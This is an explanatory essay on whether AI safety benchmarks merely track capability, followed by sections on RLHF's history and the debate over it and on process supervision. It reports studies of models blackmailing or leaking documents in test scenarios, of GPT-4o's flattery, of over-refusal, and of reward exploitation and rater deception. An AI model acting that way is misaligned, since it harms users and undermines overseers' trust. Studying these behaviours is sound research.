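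The contrast between the two scores is solid, but the low figure depends on which questions are used. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the calibration error of chat models had a 47.9% correlation with accuracy, above the cut-off. The correlation fell to −7.0% after the team adjusted a single setting in each model that makes all its confidence figures more or less extreme.

Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing several calibration methods on one model, because the model's accuracy then stays much the same. Using it to compare different models is misleading.

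### How capability work gets the safety label

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens. First, people assume that research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is about safety, even if the same work by other people would be seen as ordinary capabilities research. Second, companies report safety scores that rise with capability to look responsible, especially when regulators or the public are pressing them. Third, researchers have a reason to describe their work in terms of safety when a grantmaker funds safety.

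These are plausible, but the correlations don't show how common each one is. The best evidence is an example involving BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Its ambiguous questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and a model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Its disambiguated questions, included as a comparison, come with a passage that does contain the answer. These are close to a reading test, and their correlation is 76.8%, against −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the disambiguated score as a safety result for its Gemma models.

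Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that after the audit, BBQ accuracy is still often the only bias result that companies report in recent model releases. In one of their examples, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just have reasoned badly. Across the models they tested, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

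Ren and colleagues prefer to build the control for a model's general ability into the benchmark itself, as root-mean-square calibration error does. They think a norm of always holding the model constant when testing a safety method would be too weak. Research on robustness to blurred and otherwise corrupted images began with scores that controlled for general ability, but later work returned to scores that didn't. Norms have lasted better in some other areas, such as detecting inputs unlike the training data.

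### What a correlation across models leaves out

The audit doesn't give the slope k needed to calculate differential progress. Suppose five models, from weakest to strongest, score 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 on one safety benchmark and 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 on another. Both benchmarks have a Spearman correlation of 100% with capability, but capability makes a large difference to the first score and almost none to the second. A safety method that added five points on the second benchmark would far exceed the gap between the weakest and strongest models. On LessWrong, the commenter nostalgebraist argued that the slope is what matters for safetywashing, because nobody can advertise a tiny improvement. In reply, adamk said that the team had focused on correlations to have one standard measure, and agreed that a strongly correlated benchmark with little variation isn't necessarily open to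 safetywashing.

A correlation between safety benchmark scores and capability across models doesn't show how a particular technique affects a model. A developer could train a model to stop repeating common myths without improving its reasoning, and this would be differential progress even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. A technique might also raise jailbreak resistance by making a model better at everything, which would not be differential progress.

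*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where general knowledge was higher (r = −0.47). The correlation nearly disappeared (r = −0.03) after subtracting each model's average and each language's average, so a given model wasn't unusually hard to attack in the languages where it knew unusually much. Something else that varies between models or languages, such as safety training, may explain the original correlation.

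A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say themselves. A test that gave out random scores would easily pass their cut-off. R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say whether each one is unsafe, provides a real example. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that *specificity*, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes as harmless, correlated only weakly with capability (+0.16 with MMLU). But a model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect specificity score.

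The benchmark's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. F1 correlates strongly with MMLU (+0.76), but it is also easy to game. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, is right about 52.7% of its warnings, and scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A benchmark can therefore fail whether its correlation with MMLU is high or low, so people also have to look at what it rewards.

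Refusal tests have the same weakness. A model that refuses everything would do very well on a test of refusing harmful requests but be useless. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Which models, and how their makers trained them

Twenty-six models is a small sample. Even if they were independent, an observed correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true one between about 0% and 70%. They aren't fully independent, because only eight developers made them, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. So the benchmarks near the cut-off could easily have ended up on the other side of it. The correlations around 80% in either direction are much more reliable.

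As Wang and colleagues added models to their study, they saw how misleading small samples can be. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 on their first nine models but 0.16 on twenty. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with eighteen the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the eighteen, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

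A harder problem is that developers who train larger models may also do more safety training. The LessWrong commenter shash42 raised this and noted that if companies start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge could change from negative to positive. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing a convenient set of models. adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and might not persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. An earlier draft emphasized *model classes* more. These are groups of models trained with the same mix of techniques, and adamk thought the method makes most sense within one class.

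The default trend by definition excludes work on safety, but chat models have usually had some safety training, so their correlations mix the effects of capability with those of safety work. Base models come closer to the definition, and their correlations for jailbreak resistance run from about −60% to −80%, compared with about −30% to −45% for chat models. The natural interpretation is that more capable models are better at producing harmful text, and that training them to refuse partly hides this. That isn't certain, because base models haven't learned to refuse anything, so attacks on them test something rather different. Still, a researcher who used only chat models would probably underestimate how much capability harms jailbreak resistance, and so how much refusal training helps.

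### Have the signs held?

The main analysis covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies use different tests and often different statistics, so they can confirm the direction of a finding but not its exact percentage.

Knowledge of ethics still behaves like a capability. Desai and colleagues gave 53 models 56 benchmarks and discarded eight whose rankings of models were unreliable. They then tested whether one underlying ability could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could. When they paired an ethics benchmark with a capability benchmark, assuming two abilities barely improved the predictions, and improved them no more than it did for two capability benchmarks. The strong negative correlations also persist in some areas, with more capable models doing worse on the benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The study's main findings were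 the same for models released before and after October 2024.

The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks has probably changed from negative to positive. Ren and colleagues found moderately negative correlations for chat models, but Wang and colleagues found +0.08 across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.34 when they extended the sample to 41 models. Those last two figures may not really differ, because the statistical uncertainty is large. In *XL-SafetyBench*, more capable models were also harder to attack before the adjustment. This would follow from shash42's argument if the companies with the best models also put the most work into refusals.

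Wang and colleagues have some evidence for that explanation. When they compared models of similar capability, safety depended considerably on the developer, which accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in one safety ranking and more than half in the other. Capability therefore isn't the only thing driving the scores, though there are too few models from each developer to prove that safety training made the difference.

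The evidence on harmful tendencies is weaker than it was. Wang and colleagues tested models as agents in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak documents. More capable models behaved worse among the original 21, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later and −0.16 for all 40, so they couldn't tell whether the relationship had really weakened. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about +0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chat models. Neither study measured sycophancy, so it's unclear whether the large negative correlation for sycophancy has held.

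Newer work by Desai and colleagues also suggests that how a benchmark is graded can affect its model rankings more than its topic does. They found that tests in which a language model grades free-form answers rank models similarly, whatever the tests are meant to measure. Once they accounted for this, sharing a topic no longer helped predict how closely two benchmarks agreed. Differences in grading could therefore explain some of the apparent distance between jailbreak tests and capability tests. They can't explain all of it, since a language model also grades MT-Bench, which tracks capability closely.

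*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports an especially large effect of scoring. It tested eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf, using 684 moments at which the choice of action affects safety. General capability correlated at 0.906 with one of its scores and at 0.239 with another, which measures safety only under certain conditions. Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large enough that reporting a single capabilities correlation for phone agents would be misleading. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of small language models, likewise concludes that how much capability and safety are mixed depends heavily on how each set of tests is built.

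### Do verbal arguments mislead?

Ren and colleagues conclude that these results bear out their preference for measurement over verbal argument.

The audit's best example is adversarial robustness. ANLI, an older test with questions that people wrote to fool the models of the time, has a correlation of +81.5% with capability, while the modern jailbreak tests all have negative correlations. Someone might argue that robustness has little to do with general ability because it concerns rare worst cases, or that a truly intelligent system wouldn't fall for simple tricks. Each argument applies equally well to jailbreaks and to older tests that alter the wording of a question, so each must be wrong about one of the two kinds of test.

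The team didn't test how well people predict correlations. They listed arguments on each side and then reported the correlations, without first asking any alignment theorist for a forecast. Some verbal reasoning was also correct. The team skipped the arguments for weapons knowledge because it seemed obvious that restricting particular capabilities would correlate negatively with capability, and that verbal prediction was right. The two calibration scores also supported the 2022 advice to separate calibration from accuracy.

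The paper also suggests a distinction between knowing what is ethical and being inclined to do it. This fits its results for ETHICS, which tests knowledge, and for sycophancy, which is a matter of inclination, but the paper warns against relying on the distinction without measurements. That seems the right attitude to verbal arguments in general. They are useful for guessing which tests will separate safety from capability, but the guesses need checking.

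The conclusion goes too far when it moves from benchmarks to the things they are supposed to measure. Because MT-Bench and an online ranking based on users' votes both track capability, Ren and colleagues call many distinctions between capability and alignment with human preferences "distinctions without a difference". They have shown only that these two tests don't capture the difference. A test of pleasant conversation wouldn't reveal whether a very capable system might pursue the wrong goals. Ren and colleagues partly concede this when they note that, if such failures persist in more capable models, current benchmarks fail to capture them.

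The same problem affects *scalable oversight*, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Ren and colleagues treat GPQA as a benchmark for scalable oversight and find that scores on it track capability. But GPQA's creators meant it for experiments that test whether a person with some help can get the truth out of a model that knows more than they do. A model's own score doesn't measure this. The criticism is fair when a paper presents a higher GPQA score as progress on oversight, but not when it uses the questions to test supervision.

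### Should researchers leave scale to solve what it can?

The team advises researchers to work on problems that won't go away as models grow. This advice draws on Rich Sutton's observation in *The Bitter Lesson* that methods tuned for a fixed amount of computing power tend to lose to methods that can use more of it. If larger models will be more truthful anyway, scaling will overtake researchers who spend years making today's models truthful. adamk and colleagues add that little computing power may be available for safety if AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that it would be a mistake to use it for goals that amount to making models smarter.

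This is good advice about priorities when the benchmark captures the safety property, a condition Ren and colleagues state explicitly, and when capability improves that property enough, and soon enough. A correlation shows only how the models rank, not whether the best of them is good enough. Suppose a medical assistant's rate of dangerous errors falls from 5% to 2% as it becomes more capable. The correlation is perfect, but 2% is still too high for a hospital that needs 0.1%, and patients may be harmed while everyone waits for the next model.

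A benchmark's relationship to scale can also change. adamk and colleagues mention that TruthfulQA seemed less closely related to scale among weaker models than it does now, and they think it reasonable to predict the same change for sycophancy. If they are right, the negative figure for sycophancy is a poor guide to whether that problem will last.

The hardest question is what counts as scale solving a problem. adamk thinks researchers should look for training methods that make every safety property improve along with capability, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, might do this for truthfulness. If researchers found such methods, every safety benchmark would have a high capabilities correlation, and the audit would mark them all as open to safetywashing. A high correlation could arise because larger models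 solve the problem without help from safety researchers, or because safety researchers solved it so well that every developer now uses their method.

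## Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is adamk's example of a method that might make truthfulness rise with capability. Safety researchers developed it because they wanted AI systems to do what people want, and companies then adopted it to build chatbots. People who share worries about AI still disagree about whether it was safety research.

### Three stages of training

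After pretraining, a language model simply continues whatever text it gets. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or may write three more questions, since web pages contain both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which answers. They did it in three stages:

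1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and the contractors ranked them. A second model, the *reward model*, learned from these rankings to give each answer a number.
3. The first model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

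The reward model's numbers have a definite meaning. If it gives answer A the number r₁ and answer B the number r₂, then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal numbers mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Nobody reads the answers in the third stage, so a few tens of thousands of rankings can guide a very large amount of training. The drawback is that the model can find answers that the reward model wrongly likes. To limit this, the algorithm maximises

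r − β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability that the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that it gave the same answer after the first stage, and β sets how heavily to penalise the change. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely needs a noticeably better score to be worth it.

For the largest InstructGPT model, the third stage took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had spent on pretraining GPT-3.

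### Why safety researchers wanted it

Christiano, who led much of the early work, gave his reasons for it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He thinks the simplest plausible plan for alignment is to have people judge a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train the system to take the actions they rate highly. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people may misjudge the consequences of a complicated action, and a system might behave well only until nobody could stop it.

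Christiano's remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, still require a system to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would follow. He worked on RLHF to remove that obstacle.

Christiano first wrote about training on human feedback in 2015, and he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people's feedback from the start instead of simulating it. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into OpenAI's products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in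 November 2022, in much the same way as InstructGPT, but with conversations instead of single instructions.

### What the training did to performance

OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Ouyang and colleagues called this drop in performance an alignment tax.

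They reduced the tax by continuing some ordinary pretraining on general text during the third stage, while the model learned to score highly with the reward model. This worked better than raising β. The performance losses shrank on every test, and HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, though reading comprehension and translation stayed somewhat below. The contractors liked the answers as much as before.

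Fortune (2022) reported that reviewers and early customers much preferred InstructGPT, although it did slightly worse on some academic tests. The article suggested that such tests may be a poor guide to what businesses want. If so, a method that appears to have an alignment tax can still make the product easier to sell.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Small models did much worse on a wide range of tests afterward. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on tests that only state the question (*zero-shot*) and did about as well as before when the prompt included a few worked examples (*few-shot*), so their alignment tax was zero or negative.

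Worked examples in a prompt show a pretrained model what kind of answer the tester wants. If RLHF improves results only on tests without these examples, it has probably taught the model to recognise a question and answer it, and has added little knowledge or reasoning. The user still gets a more capable assistant, but most of the ability was already in the model, and a skilled user could have drawn it out with a better prompt.

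Later work found that the tax had not disappeared for smaller models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues studied models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that RLHF made them forget some of their pretrained abilities, including translation and reading comprehension. They compared several remedies. One of the simplest, averaging each parameter's value before and after RLHF, gave the best compromise between reward and forgetting:

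averaged value = α × (value after RLHF) + (1 − α) × (value before)

When α is 1, the model keeps everything it learned from RLHF and all the damage RLHF did, and when α is 0, it is the same as before RLHF. A developer can try values in between without retraining the model.

Comparisons of this kind are harder to make for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Their developers combine human rankings with feedback written by other models and rewards for answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, so a change in the finished model's scores can't easily be traced to human feedback alone. Wang and colleagues found that safety differs between developers at similar capability, which suggests that post-training still matters a great deal but doesn't show which part of it matters.

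There is clearer recent evidence that training on human approval can make a model worse, even when the training method works, because people's preferences can be the wrong target. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model excessively flattering. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

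### Four readings of one technique

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to RLHF on general tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code. They argue that users prefer smarter models, so training a model on user preferences for such tasks can simply make it more intelligent. They think the label "human values" hides this. The audit by Ren and colleagues gives their argument some support, since scores on tests of human preference correlate closely with capability.

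Their four possible criteria lead to different conclusions about RLHF, and even about different versions of it. In the table below, the safety score is how often a model gives truthful and informative answers, and capability means the academic tests. The safety score improved in all three cases.

| Reading | OpenAI's first version | OpenAI's corrected version | Anthropic's largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
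| Absolute gain | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ratio | Rises, partly because capability fell | Rises by less | Depends on where the capability scale starts |
| Gain beyond trend | Depends on the default | Depends on the default | Depends on the default |
| No externality | Passes | Nearly passes, since one score rose | Fails on zero-shot tests, passes on few-shot tests |

The ratio favours OpenAI's first version over the corrected one, and the rule against externalities also favours it slightly. Both rules therefore favour the model that had become worse at translation, even though the correction did not make the model less safe.

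Whether Anthropic's model passes the rule against externalities depends on whether the tester puts examples in the prompt. If capability included following clear instructions, as it does on the X-Risk Sheet, all three versions would fail, because InstructGPT was built to follow instructions better.

The test is most informative when it measures the gain beyond the default trend, but RLHF has two plausible defaults. In the first, companies train larger models and do nothing else. RLHF is clearly an improvement on that default, because contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a model more than a hundred times its size, and larger models of that generation were, if anything, less truthful. In the second, companies also find some way to make the models follow instructions, because customers want that. Several groups were publishing methods for tuning models on instructions at about the same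 time as OpenAI, and Hendrycks and Mazeika note that search engines, translation systems and recommender systems were already learning from human feedback. Measured against this default, RLHF's contribution is only what it did better or sooner than the alternatives.

The differential progress test also depends on the safety score, and InstructGPT's results were mixed. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. A model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better, and OpenAI told the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers during training to put helpfulness to the user first.

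### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

Anthropic's team collected preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowd workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the worse of two. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness judgements, and vice versa. The helpfulness data rewards complying and the harmlessness data rewards declining, but a reward model trained on both could learn when each was appropriate.

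So "RLHF" covers two kinds of training that can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose that the safety score is the share of dangerous requests that a model turns down, and that by default it falls by one point for each point of capability, so that k is −1. These numbers are invented:

| Comparisons used | Capability change | Safety change | Safety change expected by default | Differential progress |
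|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +6 | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Harmlessness only | −1 | +30 | +1 | +29 |
| Both | +5 | +20 | −5 | +25 |

A project that uses both kinds of data has a good total but breaks the rule against externalities. But if a company is going to train on helpfulness anyway, a safety team that adds the harmlessness data should be compared with the first row. The team's work changes capability by −1 and safety by +29, which is 28 points of differential progress with no externality. The same work therefore passes or fails depending on whether the team is also held responsible for the helpfulness data.

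Separating the data is therefore a good idea, and it lets funders support one kind without the other. It has two limits. As with other refusal tests, a model can improve its score in the example by refusing too much, so someone also has to check that it still answers harmless requests. Both kinds of data also go through the same algorithm, so a researcher who makes RLHF more efficient helps whoever is collecting either kind, and companies collect a lot of helpfulness data.

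The commercial effect of harmlessness training is also easy to miss, because capability scores don't measure it. Nielsen compares practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. Similarly, he thinks AI would have attracted much less money and attention if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting abuse.

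### What would have happened anyway

Christiano and Hendrycks argued about this in January 2023, in a forum discussion of an interview with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman had said that capabilities and alignment were "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other.

In the comment that opened the argument, Christiano rejected the idea that making systems more capable makes them safer, at least where the danger is a system that tries to cause harm. That danger depends, he argued, on how safe systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But he agreed with Altman that much useful safety work also makes AI more useful, and gave RLHF and robustness as examples. He thought avoiding all such work would give up realistic approaches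 to safety in exchange for small delays.

Hendrycks, replying under the name Dan H, accepted that the balance between safety and capability is what ultimately matters, but thought it a bad rule for making decisions. He argued that researchers are uncertain about their side effects, have strong incentives to make models more capable, and are good at persuading themselves that their work is worth it. A rule of minimizing externalities leaves less room for these problems, especially if thousands of people have to follow it. He cited InstructGPT as a warning, because he thought OpenAI's alignment team had been instrumental in bringing ChatGPT forward, which had made Google more competitive and sent billions of dollars into AI.

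Dan H prefers measurement to common sense here too, because results in deep learning are often hard to make sense of even afterwards.

Christiano wanted measurement as well, but of a different quantity. He proposed judging research by

safety progress − X × (how much sooner powerful AI arrives)

where X is the harm done by each unit of acceleration. This differs from the slope k used so far. The slope is the safety that would come with extra capability by default, whereas X is a price for getting the capability early. Christiano said he would rather have 10 units of safety and 1 of capability than 1 unit of safety and none. If a unit of capability brings a unit of acceleration, that holds whenever 10 − X is more than 1, so X has to be less than 9. Someone who thinks acceleration is extremely dangerous could put X above 9 and side with Hendrycks without disagreeing about any experiment.

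Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people to capabilities work would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. If powerful AI were ten years off, a 1% speedup would bring it about five weeks sooner.

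The estimate is an average, and critics argue that RLHF wasn't a typical case. One commenter in the discussion thought that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people worried about safety, and gave Christiano's work on human feedback as the main example. Christiano answered that where safety-minded people had sped AI up, they had mostly done so by spending money on larger models earlier than others would have, above all with GPT-3. That advance in capability was deliberate rather than a side effect. Amodei has since confirmed that his safety team at OpenAI did the scaling work, partly because it thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously. Counting a safety team's work as safety research would therefore have included a very large capabilities gain, which supports Hendrycks's side more than Christiano's, even though RLHF didn't cause it.

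### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

The most detailed attempt to estimate how much RLHF accelerated AI is in the comments on Christiano's essay. The main critic there, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF deserved at least half of the credit.

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. He estimated that it might vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation might depend on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. He thought it was reasonable to attribute $10 billion of that, or 8% to 20%, to the fastest-growing consumer product in history.

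Christiano first objected that if people credited every important event with an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the total. He later withdrew part of this objection, because when effects are independent, the variance is the sum of their squares. If yearly investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

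Once they agreed on what to count, their estimates were fairly close. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the delay at eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go to more dangerous research than most AI spending, and that the release had brought in large companies he considered less careful. He also feared that having Google and Microsoft in the race would make regulation harder.

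Habryka and Christiano disagreed much more about RLHF's share. If RLHF accounts for at least half of Habryka's estimate, its share is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's figure is close to zero, because he thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He attributed the excitement to a free, easy chat interface and to the public not knowing how good language models already were.

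Several pieces of evidence bear on this, and none is clean:

- *Two OpenAI models.* OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and used reinforcement learning against a reward model for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. Both models learned from human ratings, however, so the comparison shows only what the reinforcement-learning stage added. OpenAI may also have changed other things between them.
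- *The ten-month wait.* Altman said in his interview that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months, and that nobody had built a good chat product with it. This supports Christiano's view that the interface mattered. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had for a long time forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, which may be why nobody did.
- *Microsoft's Bing chatbot.* In early 2023 the chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had not used RLHF, took this as a sign that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

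One commenter suggested that RLHF is only modestly better than imitation at producing good answers, but has a larger advantage in avoiding bad ones. That would reconcile much of the evidence, since average test scores would hardly change while a company worried about embarrassing replies would see a large difference. It would also mean that RLHF sped up the release of chatbots mainly by making them safer, an effect that neither a capability test nor the rule against externalities would have detected.

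Christiano doesn't think bringing a release forward by weeks does much harm. He guesses that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. He also argues that delay can do harm. If people avoid making AI useful, they underestimate it for longer, and progress is more abrupt once they realize what it can do. He expects most good safety research to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones, so he thinks slower progress now isn't worth a sprint later.

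That argument depends on how the time gained is used. As Christiano says, there wasn't much work on reducing AI risk in 2018, so a week of delay then may have been worth less than a week of delay later. But speeding up the early period doesn't automatically lengthen the later one, because extra investment may speed up both.

### What researchers learned from it

Christiano also argues that RLHF made better research possible. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, use the same methods for learning a reward from an expensive supervisor. Working on a basic solution also shows researchers how it fails. He thinks that without RLHF, it would be much harder to build realistic examples of a model that misleads the people who rate it.

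Critics worry that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid answers that look bad but not bad answers that look fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models without it, and that if RLHF didn't exist, companies would hide the same problems with cruder fixes. This is a fair reply for researchers, but it helps less with customers and managers, who mostly see the finished product.

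More damagingly, he concedes that the work meant to follow RLHF, such as debate and breaking tasks into parts, didn't work well even on models as large as GPT-3. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the work turned out to need. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that succeeded at a smaller scale, so having it early may have helped less than he had hoped.

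The more likely it is that someone else would have developed RLHF, the less harm its inventors did by speeding it up and the less good they did by providing it. Christiano argues that timing and quality still matter, because safety researchers got a head start on the next problem and companies got a cleaner method than they might have improvised. Both improve safety only if researchers used the head start, and by his own account the follow-up work was slow to succeed.

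He wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important problem, such as models that don't tell users what they know, tasks whose results people can't easily check, or rare failures too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. By that standard, RLHF work isn't automatically alignment research, and a paper published now that halved the data RLHF needs would be a capabilities paper unless its authors could say which of these problems it helped with.

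## Supervising the steps of a model's reasoning

Christiano's list of problems includes tasks whose results people can't easily check. For these tasks, a supervisor can check the reasoning as well as the answer. This is possible with language models because they solve hard problems better when they first write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step.

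Process and outcome supervision differ most when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a model must find the numerator x of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has the denominator 3x − 7. Cross-multiplying x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 gives 5x = 6x − 14, so x is 14. If the model mistakenly writes 5x = 6x + 14 and then drops the minus sign from x = −14, it also answers 14. Outcome supervision rewards this solution as much as the correct one, while process supervision marks the faulty line as wrong.

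In practice a second model learns to do the marking. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the standard definitions. An *outcome reward model* reads a question q and a whole solution x, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right:

p = ORM(q, x)

A *process reward model* makes an estimate for each step xₜ, given the question and the steps before it:

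pₜ = PRM(q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Outcome supervision takes little human effort in mathematics because a program can check the answers. Process supervision originally needed people, since no simple program could check whether a line of argument was reasonable.

### OpenAI's experiment

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods on MATH, a set of hard problems with checkable answers. They took a version of GPT-4 that had never had RLHF, trained it a little more to put each step on its own line, and used it to write all the solutions. Contractors then labelled the steps positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

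A reward model learns very little from labels on obviously bad solutions. So the team mostly gave the contractors solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The process reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimates for the steps:

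score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the scores of ten steps at 0.99 each gives a solution a score of 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.2, the solution's score falls to 0.18, so a single doubtful step is enough to make it low.

To test the reward models, the team had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Each reward model chose the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the answer. The process model's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than a vote for the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from science and maths exams too recent to be in the pretraining data, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the vote 61.3%.

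This comparison is uneven because the outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, which the team had also selected differently. So the team ran a second experiment with much smaller models and identical training solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Process supervision still did better at every dataset size. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found the two methods about equally accurate on school maths. Lightman and colleagues think the studies differ because of the amount of data, since in their own experiments a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels.

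### What a maths score can show

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds the qualification "at least in the math domain". OpenAI hoped this result would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model that learns only from outcomes may get the reward in ways its trainers didn't intend. The company also expected models trained on steps to reason in ways that people can follow more easily.

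The experiment measured neither of these things. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the results were about improving or eliciting capabilities, and related to safety only by analogy. The objection is right, because every score is the share of MATH problems with a correct final answer, and the 2024 audit used MATH as one of its twelve tests of general capability. The experiment therefore shows a clear gain in capabilities (ΔC) but doesn't measure the change in safety (ΔS).

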